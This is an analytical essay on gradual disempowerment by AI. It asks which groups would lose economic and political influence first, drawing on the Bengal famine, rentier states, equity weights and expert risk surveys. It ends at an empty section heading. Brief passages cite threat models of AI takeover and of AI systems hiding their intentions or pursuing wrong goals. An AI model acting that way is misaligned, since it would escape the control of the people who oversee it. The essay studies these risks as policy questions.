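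## Who would lose economic and political influence first?

People could lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. If so, who loses influence first would depend on whose work AI replaces first and on what other sources of income or influence those people still have.

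### Why governments and companies need people

A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educate their children. Its soldiers come from the same population as protesters and can refuse to shoot them. Companies need workers, and they need customers who earn enough to buy their products. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

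Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because little gets done without their labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
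4. Companies and governments already profit from some things that harm people, and AI would help them do more of those things.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that earns more by replacing its workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence decisions, and might struggle even to stay alive.

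Each decision to use more AI could make sense to the person making it. A firm that kept all its accountants might lose customers to a cheaper rival that had replaced its own with AI, and a country that limited AI might fall behind one that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humans as a whole, so they leave open who would lose influence first. Nobody has measured the loss of influence by income. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of AI and disempowerment by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looked instead for chatbot conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

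### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income. The economy then grows tenfold while their total income only doubles, because the rest goes to AI-run businesses that mostly buy from one another. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share of income has fallen from 100 to 20 per cent. They might still hold elections while officials rely on AI systems to write and carry out the laws.

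In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this might first appear as rising prices for goods that take a lot of resources to produce.

Rising prices for necessities such as food could harm poor people first, because they spend a larger share of their income on them. Suppose one household lives on $300 a month and spends $150 of it on food, while another lives on $5,000 and spends $600. If the price of food doubles, the first household needs its entire income to buy the same food. The second needs 24 per cent of its income and can cut other spending. The same economy could therefore bring absolute disempowerment to the first household and only relative disempowerment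 to the second.

### Rice and wages in Bengal

Something like this happened in Bengal, then part of British India, in 1943. Estimates of deaths from the famine and the diseases that followed range from about 800,000 to 3.8 million. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starved mainly because they had lost the means to acquire food, and that food was not exceptionally scarce. By his figures, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

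Sen's explanation rests on *entitlement*, his term for the set of goods a person can legally obtain by working, trading, owning or receiving transfers, whether or not they deserve them. A farmer who grows rice can eat it, but a labourer has to sell his work for a wage and then buy rice with it, so he can starve if either exchange goes badly.

In Bengal, the second exchange collapsed. The government was printing money to pay for the war against Japan, and people with war-related jobs had more to spend. Farmers and traders held rice back because they expected its price to rise further. Sen found records of wages and prices from one rural area, where people measured rice in seers of a little under a kilogram:

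- December 1941: a day's wage of 0.37 rupees ÷ 0.14 rupees per seer = 2.6 seers
- May 1943: a day's wage of 0.50 rupees ÷ 0.78 rupees per seer = 0.64 seers

The labourer's pay had risen by 35 per cent, but it bought 76 per cent less rice. If he had a wife and two children and spent his whole wage on rice, each of them would have had about 620 grams a day in 1941 and 150 grams, or a little over 500 calories, in 1943. This assumes he found work every day, and there is some evidence that work had become scarcer.

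People who sold goods and services had the same problem. By the summer of 1943, a village barber received less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in December 1941. Fishermen suffered because hungry people stopped buying fish, and because the government had removed boats from much of the coast and rivers so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them.

Sen used a survey of 386 villages to compare occupations. The table shows how many families in each occupation became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944.

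| Family's occupation | Became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Owning land that others farmed | 1.6% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

These rates may be too low, since a survey taken afterwards would miss families in which everyone had died or left. In five villages in the hard-hit Faridpur district, 52 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18 per cent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families.

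Sharecroppers are the most informative group. They owned no land and were often no better off than labourers in normal times, when a labourer's fixed wage might even have seemed safer. But sharecroppers were paid a share of the harvest, which they could eat. Two equally poor families could therefore have very different chances in the famine, depending on whether they were paid in crops or wages.

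Bengal also provides some support for the idea that governments look after the people they need. Calcutta's factories were important to the war, and schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. Starving people from the villages came to the city, and at the end of October 1943 the government decided to remove them.

But the villages also needed farm labourers, and this did not save them, because there were so many that a landowner could easily find another. People who are useful as a group have little power if each of them is easy to replace.

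### Was there really enough rice?

The main criticism of Sen's account is that Bengal did run short of rice. In an exchange with Sen, the historian Mark Tauger argued that a plant disease had badly damaged the rice crop of late 1942. He added that Sen's supply figures came mainly from forecasts made before the harvest, which might have missed the damage.

Sen replied that the remark about forecasts concerned one table of unadjusted figures in the official inquiry's report, according to The New York Review of Books. His book had also used the inquiry's adjusted figures, which gave a similar result. But an adjustment can't fully correct a forecast if nobody measured the damage. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, a study of the famine, acknowledges that economic historians still disagree about the causes.

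If Tauger is right, Sen was wrong about why rice became so expensive, but his evidence about who could no longer afford it is still useful. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen accepted that a fall in food supply can be a major cause of a famine. He argued that even then, one has to explain why some groups lose the ability to get food and others don't.

Devereux, a famine researcher, objects that Sen gives economic causes too much weight compared with political ones. People can also starve because an army takes their grain or a government blocks relief, whatever their wages. This matters for AI because people who lost their incomes might also have lost the political power to demand help.

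An AI boom could repeat the economic part of what happened in Bengal. People with a stake in AI would have more to spend, while a cleaner's wage stayed the same or fell. She could afford less food if its price rose or her wage fell. A family that grew its own food would have some protection, as sharecroppers did in Bengal, unless it had to sell its land. Some peasants there sold too much of their rice when the price first rose and had to buy it back later for much more.

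### People who leave no records

The Invisibility Hypothesis, a conjecture by Lechuga López and Lara, is that informal workers who leave few records could lose credit, insurance and contracts before machines can do their jobs. Like the labourers in Bengal, these workers would still have work to sell. Lechuga López and Lara call them *economically invisible*. A *machine-legible* person, by contrast, has a stable identity, traceable payments, and output that an AI system can measure and compare with other people's.

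Imagine two equally good tailors, one who sells through a website and is paid into a bank account, and another who sews for her neighbours and takes cash. A bank's AI system can check the first tailor's income, so it approves her loan for a second sewing machine. It refuses the other tailor because it can't assess her risk. A year later, the first tailor has twice the output and a record of repaying a loan, which helps her win a contract for school uniforms. The other has the same customers as before and now competes with a larger business, even though no sewing has been automated.

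The hypothesis also holds that people in poor regions could lose their bargaining power. Colonial economies exploited people brutally, but they needed those people's labour, and workers could sometimes use that need to bargain or resist. Lechuga López and Lara fear that a highly automated world economy might need only land and minerals from poor regions, leaving the people who live there with nothing to withhold.

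Few studies have tested the hypothesis directly. The inequalities that Lechuga López and Lara cite, such as the concentration of computing power in a few places, would exist even if the hypothesis were false. A better test would follow informal workers who had always repaid their loans and measure how many could still borrow after their lenders adopted AI.

There is also evidence that automated lending can include people whom banks used to ignore. In Kenya, M-Shwari has used phone and mobile-money records since 2012 to decide on small loans, including loans to people with no banking history. This helps a market trader who uses her phone every day, but not someone who borrows her brother's phone once a week.

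Many economically marginal people have never had a bank loan or insurance, so they can't lose either. The hypothesis applies more to people who get credit from someone who knows them, such as a shopkeeper or a village lender, and who would lose it if a larger company with an automated system replaced that lender. Being on record can also hurt people. Robodebt, for example, affected Australians whose incomes the government could see.

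### Does oil money free governments from their citizens?

Some governments already need little from their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country that lives largely on outside income, usually from oil, a *rentier state*. An oilfield employs few people, and the money it earns can go straight to the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments depend less on their citizens. People take less part in politics because the government doesn't have to tax them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

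*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the comparison too bluntly when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens generally have free health care and schooling but little say in who governs them, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Venezuela came closer to absolute disempowerment after its oil income collapsed, and more than 7 million people have left since about 2014.

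Most of the poorest workers in the Gulf states are foreigners. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreign, and migrants from countries such as Nepal and Bangladesh do most of the manual work. These governments depend far more on migrants' labour than on citizens' labour, yet they treat citizens much better. As in Bengal, employers can easily replace individual labourers. Citizenship and family ties to the rulers seem to protect people better than usefulness does, which counts against the argument that people have influence because others need their work.

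Norway is the best-known exception to the idea that oil weakens democracy. It discovered its first large oilfield in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with strong unions and high taxes. The government put much of the income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, and its guideline is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Elected politicians still decide how to use the money, and voters can remove them.

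A poor country can also remain democratic after discovering valuable resources. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there soon afterwards. It kept holding elections, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. But Botswana remains one of the world's most unequal countries, so many poor people kept their vote without gaining much of the wealth.

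Researchers disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely than others to become democracies. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) compared countries with their own past over long periods and found no such effect. Some oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil.

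Norway is only a partial counterexample to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, though, because its government never stopped needing its people. Most Norwegian adults work, and ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending. No country has yet been able to run its economy, offices and army without people. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income if they are in place before it arrives, but many of the world's poorest people live under governments that were weak or unaccountable before AI.

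### Votes and strikes

People might resist losing influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out organised resistance and for expecting much the same outcome everywhere. Countries differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers. The European Union, for example, may be better able than the United States to support people who lose their jobs.

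Jedlička also points out that AI is displacing skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had a union and public sympathy, and the studios still needed their work.

The poor have had less success when they resisted alone. In the Swing Riots of 1830, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Courts sentenced hundreds of them to transportation to Australia, and 19 were hanged. If resistance mainly protects workers who can organise, the economically marginal could lose influence first even where organised workers resist successfully.

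Each person has one vote, whatever her wage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers the fear of gradual disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If strikes and spending lost their power but votes did not, poor people might gain influence relative to professionals.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain effective. A government with an automated police force would have less to fear from ignoring an election or a protest, and laws might become too complex for people to understand without AI. Voting also doesn't help people who live under a dictatorship, or migrants who can't vote where they work.

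### Who has influence to lose?

People with little influence have less of it to lose, so the salaried middle class may see the largest early fall. Lindsey (2022) argues in *The declining leverage and status of ordinary people* that American manual workers lost most of their power decades ago. In 1950, car workers won a contract from General Motors that promised regular pay rises, and a strike in a major industry could disrupt the national economy. As factories automated or moved abroad, people who would once have worked in them found jobs in shops, restaurants and delivery, where organising is harder. Workers' living standards continued to rise, but their bargaining power fell.

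Managers and professionals gained influence over the same period, as their share of American workers rose from about 10 per cent in 1900 to about 35 per cent now. If AI makes many of them unnecessary, they could lose the kind of leverage factory workers lost earlier. The difficulty some young people have had finding their first office job since ChatGPT's release may be an early sign.

Research on American politics partly supports the view that ordinary people have little influence left. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions. It found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Poor people can benefit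 from the same overlap, but they would lose this protection if the rich no longer wanted public schools and hospitals to keep workers productive.

The people who lose the most influence are not necessarily harmed the most. A lawyer who loses her job and her access to politicians may still own a house. A street vendor's only influence may be that a local councillor needs her vote and so keeps the police from taking her stall. If the councillor stops needing votes, the vendor could lose her livelihood.

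People who live on wages would probably lose influence before people who own shares and land. But wealth might not protect owners forever, because AI-run companies could eventually outgrow them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's property when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to factory owners.

### Could the poor gain while losing influence?

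Cheap AI services could improve poor people's lives even if their influence declined. In Lechuga López and Lara's most hopeful scenario, a person in a remote village has the same access to medical diagnosis and teaching as someone in a rich city. They offer no data showing that this is happening, and they note that intelligence can't replace missing infrastructure. A correct pneumonia diagnosis helps much less if the nearest antibiotics are a day's travel away.

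Transfers could do more, because people can spend money on whatever they lack. Suppose a farm labourer earns $2,000 a year and an office clerk earns $20,000. AI then replaces the clerk but not the labourer, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone $6,000 a year. The clerk's income would fall by 70 per cent to $6,000 while the labourer's would quadruple to $8,000, so the middle class would lose first and the poor would gain.

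The labourer and the clerk now both depend on the government, though. If it later halves the payment, the labourer has $5,000 and the clerk $3,000. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of redistribution gives the state economic power over citizens who have lost much of their influence on it. In Sen's terms, a transfer is the form of entitlement that depends most on someone else's willingness to give.

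Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. A cut of that size matters far more to a family that relies on the payment for heating than to one that saves it.

Transfers between countries are less secure, because the recipients can't vote in the country that pays. If most AI profits go to companies in the United States and China, a poor country without such companies will have little to tax, and its people will depend on foreign governments to share the money. In 2025 the US government closed its main aid agency, USAID, which had paid for clinics and food aid in many of the world's poorest countries.

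## Should the order of harm change which AI risks get priority?

Governments and donors have limited money for reducing AI risk, so they have to choose whose losses to prevent first. If poor people would usually lose the most and recover last, that seems like a reason to start with the risks they face. But a risk that threatens everyone also threatens the poor, and some philosophers think the number of people who could live in the future matters far more than any difference between rich and poor today.

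### Three views about whose losses come first

Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. The philosophers Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom have argued for giving very high priority to preventing extinction. They count lives equally whenever they are lived, and far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Ord wrote that caring only about the present favours "a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". On this view, who suffers first in a disaster matters much less than whether humanity recovers from it.

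*Prioritarians* give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Derek Parfit set out the idea in a 1991 lecture, and the law professor Matthew Adler has since applied it to government policy. Suppose one person has a well-being of 10 and another has 50, and we can give either 5 units to the first person or 6 to the second. A prioritarian could choose to give the 5 because the first person has so much less, while someone who wants the largest total would give the 6.

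Other writers reject the choice between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that both come partly from the same causes, such as competition between companies and a lack of accountability. They had helped to write a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and critics had complained that it would distract people from harms AI was already causing.

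A person can hold more than one of these views. A prioritarian may still want to prevent extinction above all, since it would kill everyone who is badly off.

### How equity weights change a comparison

An equity weight counts a loss for more when the person who bears it is poorer:

w = (reference income / income)^η

The reference income is the income at which a dollar counts as one dollar. η (eta) sets how quickly the weight on a dollar rises as income falls. If η is 0, everyone's dollars count the same. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the reference income.

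Suppose programme X would avert $10 million of losses among people on $60,000 a year, while programme Y would avert $2 million among people on $10,000. The table uses $60,000 as the reference income, so X's benefit is always worth $10 million.

| η | Weight for people on $10,000 | Weighted benefit of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | $4.9 million |
| 1 | 6 | $12 million |
| 1.5 | 14.7 | $29.4 million |

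Without weights, X ranks higher, by 10 to 2. With η at 1, Y ranks higher, by 12 to 10, and it does so at any η above about 0.9. The choice of reference income doesn't affect the ranking. If it were $30,000, the weights at η = 1 would be 0.5 and 3, and Y would still rank higher, by 6 to 5.

The formula is accurate only for losses that are small compared with a person's income, so it understates how much a poor family suffers from losing half of what it has.

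Equity weights don't require a prioritarian view. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends them as a way to make each dollar in a calculation represent the same amount of well-being, whoever receives it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, setting η at 1 achieves this. A prioritarian would use a higher η to give the poor extra weight.

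Governments have used different values. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0, but for comparing present benefits with future ones. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the latest edition of the Green Book, the UK's manual for judging public spending, encourages officials more strongly to use such weights where relevant.

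The US government briefly went further. In November 2023 it issued guidance that let its agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with η at 1.4. The guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until the government withdrew it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At 1.4, programme Y would have been worth $24.6 million.

One objection is that weights can justify wasteful projects. If averting Y's $2 million of losses cost $5 million, the weighted benefit of $12 million would still make it look worthwhile, but the people it protects would probably rather have the $5 million in cash. This is a good objection if the government would give them the cash, but if it wouldn't, averting Y may be the only help they get.

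Weights are harder to justify when lives are at stake. *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that the American weights could produce "inequities in protection" from the risk of death. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, a government that valued lives by that willingness alone would count the life of someone on $60,000 six times as much as the life of someone on $10,000. Weights with η at 1 would make the two lives count equally. With η at 1.4, the poorer person's life would count about twice as much. Some prioritarians might accept that, but a government that promises equal protection would find it hard to defend.

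### Why the weights matter less for extinction

Suppose a relief programme would certainly save 50,000 poor people. For the same money, an AI safety programme would lower by 1 in 10,000 the chance that all 8 billion people die. On average, the safety programme would save 800,000 lives, 16 times as many.

Suppose we count each poor person's life six times, and half the world's people are poor. The relief programme's score rises from 50,000 to 300,000. The safety programme's score also rises, to 2.8 million, because half of the people it protects are poor. The safety programme still scores about nine times as high as the relief programme, down from 16 times.

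The size of the reduction in risk matters much more than the weights. Adding weights raises the reduction in the chance of extinction that the safety programme needs to be as good as the other programme from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 93,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of AI safety work accurately enough to tell these two numbers apart.

Even the risk itself is very uncertain. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century at 10 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at about 0.4 per cent. Good forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so their lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

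Averaging over this uncertainty tends to favour the higher estimates. If someone thinks it equally likely that a programme lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 or by 1 in 10 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the lower figure has almost no effect on it. An advocate could therefore defend almost any project by insisting that a large effect is possible.

Counting future people makes this problem worse. Suppose human survival would allow another 100 trillion people to live. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth 100,000 lives on average, twice as many as the relief programme would certainly save. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it is a reason not to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what we do.

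### A case for preventing catastrophe that counts only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to avoid the problem by leaving out future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

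Their calculation has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of about 9 billion people. If everyone is equally likely to die in it, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US transport department used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
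4. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is larger than the cost, even without counting anyone outside the United States. On these assumptions, the package would be worth funding if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 1,600. That is a much less extreme bet than one in a billion, but nobody can check the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is still a judgement.

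The estimated benefit also depends on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to die. In past disasters short of extinction, poorer people have often been more likely to die. If Americans were half as likely to die as Shulman and Thornley assume, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the maximum cost. But they think a risk reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the package worth about $1.6 trillion even with Americans' risk halved. People in poorer countries might gain more safety from the package, but they could afford to pay much less for it.

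A policy based on the interests of future generations could require far more sacrifice from people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think a government that fully accepted the longtermist argument would have to raise taxes, especially on consumption, and cut spending on pensions and many kinds of medical care. Poor people would probably bear much of the burden, because they spend most of their income and depend most on public services. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters in a democracy would reject such a policy, and that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce extinction risk by almost as much.

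### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that dramatic warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, especially to disadvantaged groups. It notes that MacAskill himself accepts that longtermism would direct some resources away from the global poor.

Jecker and colleagues also question who sets the priorities. Many of the warnings about extinction come from leaders of companies that make money from AI, and a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America. A warning can still be correct whoever gives it. Jecker and colleagues don't claim that the risk of extinction is zero, and they recommend taking it seriously alongside other problems.

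In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument about distraction by showing people different accounts of the dangers of AI. Their three online experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme. Those who read about extinction became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

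That is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. But worrying about two risks is easier than funding both, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The effects of extinction warnings are also hard to establish. Critics say they increase hype and investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made people more interested in AI and the rapid development that followed made them more worried about extinction. Even if the warnings increased investment, that wouldn't necessarily leave less money for present problems.

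### Do present harms and extinction have the same causes?

If present harms and future risks had the same causes, the dispute over money would matter less, because the same work could reduce both. Brauner and Chan give two main causes. One is the technical problem that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to find the patients who needed the most care, with past spending as the measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could do much greater damage.

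The other cause is that organisations face pressure to use AI quickly and seldom have to answer for the results. Brauner and Chan cite the Dutch childcare scandal, in which they say the tax office falsely accused families on the basis of AI risk profiles. This account blames the software too much, since officials chose the penalty. A perfectly accurate model would have spared some families, but it would not have made the penalty fairer.

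The scandal is better evidence for a shared lack of accountability than for a shared technical problem. Independent audits, which Brauner and Chan recommend, could help with both present and future harms. Other work helps with only one. A faster appeals tribunal could help a parent with an unfair debt but wouldn't stop an engineered virus, and research on whether an AI agent is hiding its intentions wouldn't help that parent. Brauner and Chan accept that present and future harms sometimes require different work, so funders would still have to choose.

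### Could early harm grow into a catastrophe?

Another practical reason to help the economically marginal first is that their losses might make a wider catastrophe more likely. If so, even someone who cared only about extinction should want to prevent those losses.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes one way this might happen. A *polycrisis* is a set of problems that make one another worse. Bales assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. He then makes three claims:

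- *HARMS*: AI will do damage in several distinct ways, such as through cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentration of wealth.
- *INTERACTION*: these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- *CATASTROPHE*: the combined harm will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, or to lead to something that does.

For example, a cyberattack might close a country's hospitals for a week. If mass unemployment had already cut tax income, the government might be unable to pay for repairs, and the hospitals could stay closed for months.

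Bales's main reason for claiming that harms interact is that some weaken a society's ability to deal with others. An emergency can use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is. Two of his other mechanisms depend on inequality.

One of these is unrest. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. On this account, poverty alone is not the main trigger, and graduates who can't find the careers they expected might be more likely than street vendors to lead a revolt, though they would need wider support.

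The other mechanism is inaction by the rich. A wealthy family can use a private hospital when the public one closes, and live in a gated community if there is violence outside. It may then know less about the damage and have less reason to stop it. If such families hold most of the power, problems that begin among the poor could grow for longer.

From there, Bales sees three possible routes to catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control over everyone else, people could gradually hand the running of society to AI systems, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover. He calls all three speculative, and he leaves out most of the ways AI might help because he wants to examine what could go badly wrong. His paper is therefore a reason to study the possibility, but he does not claim it is likely.

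Covid-19 is a partial test, since it combined mass illness, job losses and disinformation. It killed millions of people and weakened some governments, but it did not cause a lasting collapse. A worse set of crises might, but harms can interact without causing a full catastrophe.

### Unfair AI and social unrest

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about biased systems. Suppose an AI system gives one group longer prison sentences than another for the same crimes. People who spend longer in prison may find it harder to get work afterwards and be more likely to reoffend. Their new convictions become training data for the next system, which treats the group even more harshly.

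Bohdal and colleagues compare this process to compound interest. If each new system were 5 per cent more biased than the last, bias would be 63 per cent greater after ten rounds. The 5 per cent rate is only an illustration, because they don't estimate the real one. Developers can correct a bias once they find it, which would break the cycle.

They fear that such a group might protest and eventually turn to violence, especially if climate change were also making life harder. They give Syria, where a severe drought came before the 2011 uprising, as an example of several pressures combining. Researchers disagree about how much the drought contributed to the uprising, and AI had no part in it.

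The scandals over automated benefits are closer to what Bohdal and colleagues describe, and they did not lead to violence. Australians took Robodebt to court, and a royal commission investigated it. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare allowance scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. Both countries had independent courts and a free press, so people had nonviolent ways to challenge the government. The risk of violence could be greater in countries where people lack them.

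The evidence that early harm makes catastrophe more likely is therefore thin. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms from AI could magnify other threats to humanity, but describes itself as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research. Even if the link is real, helping the poor would be the best way to prevent catastrophe only if it lowered the risk by more per dollar than alternatives such as better laboratory security. The ordinary reasons for helping people who are about to lose their homes apply whether or not doing so lowers that risk.

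### Would early harm serve as a warning?

Early harm could also make a catastrophe less likely by persuading people to act in time. Bales accepts that dramatic AI accidents might lead to stricter regulation, but he doubts that this would outweigh the damage, because a society in crisis is worse at responding to anything.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced a lasting public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. This suggests that visible job losses could increase support for controls on AI, although concern in a survey does not necessarily lead to a change in the law.

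A harm can serve as a warning only if someone with power notices it. Harm to poor people often goes uncounted, as most early Covid-19 infections in Mumbai's slums did.

Officials can also see a problem and fail to act on it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, kept issuing automated fraud accusations for 16 months after a judge blamed one of them on a software fault.

Even a strict longtermist has a reason to care who is harmed first, because the rest of the world might miss the warning if the first victims of a dangerous kind of AI failure were poor. Counting those victims properly would cost little compared with most safety measures.

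Some early harms, however, would be misleading warnings of later ones. Robodebt exposed officials who ignored legal advice, but fixing it did not show anyone how to control a capable AI system. A government could correct every unfair debt and still be unprepared for an engineered pathogen. A sudden AI takeover might come without warning.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is the 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and included researchers, policy advisers and people from industry. They answered between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

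Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about. They divided 100 points among five outcomes, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

The experts estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The table shows four of the risks they considered most severe.

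| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with precautions. Two of the five risks that stayed above that level, concentration of power and inequality, are directly about who gains and who loses from AI. The experts reached this result without using equity weights. Some said that inequality is built into the economy and that the companies developing AI are well placed to keep its benefits.

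A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic in these figures. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly economic output, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

The experts' estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. The sample was also narrow, since 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America.

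A ranking by severity also does not show where money would do the most good, because the survey did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. Precautions appear to work better against competition between developers than against concentration of power, but the experts may have imagined quite different precautions.

The experts agreed more about who should act. They rated AI users and the affected public as most vulnerable to the risks, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

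Developers have a financial reason to do less than the experts want. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival, while most of the safety benefit goes to people who have never paid the company anything.

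## How could laws, safety tests and relief programmes take account of who is hit first?

Developers have a financial reason to do too little about safety, so California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some precautions by law. Each law must set how severe a harm has to be before developers must plan for it or report it, and that threshold affects whose losses count.

### How much harm counts as severe?

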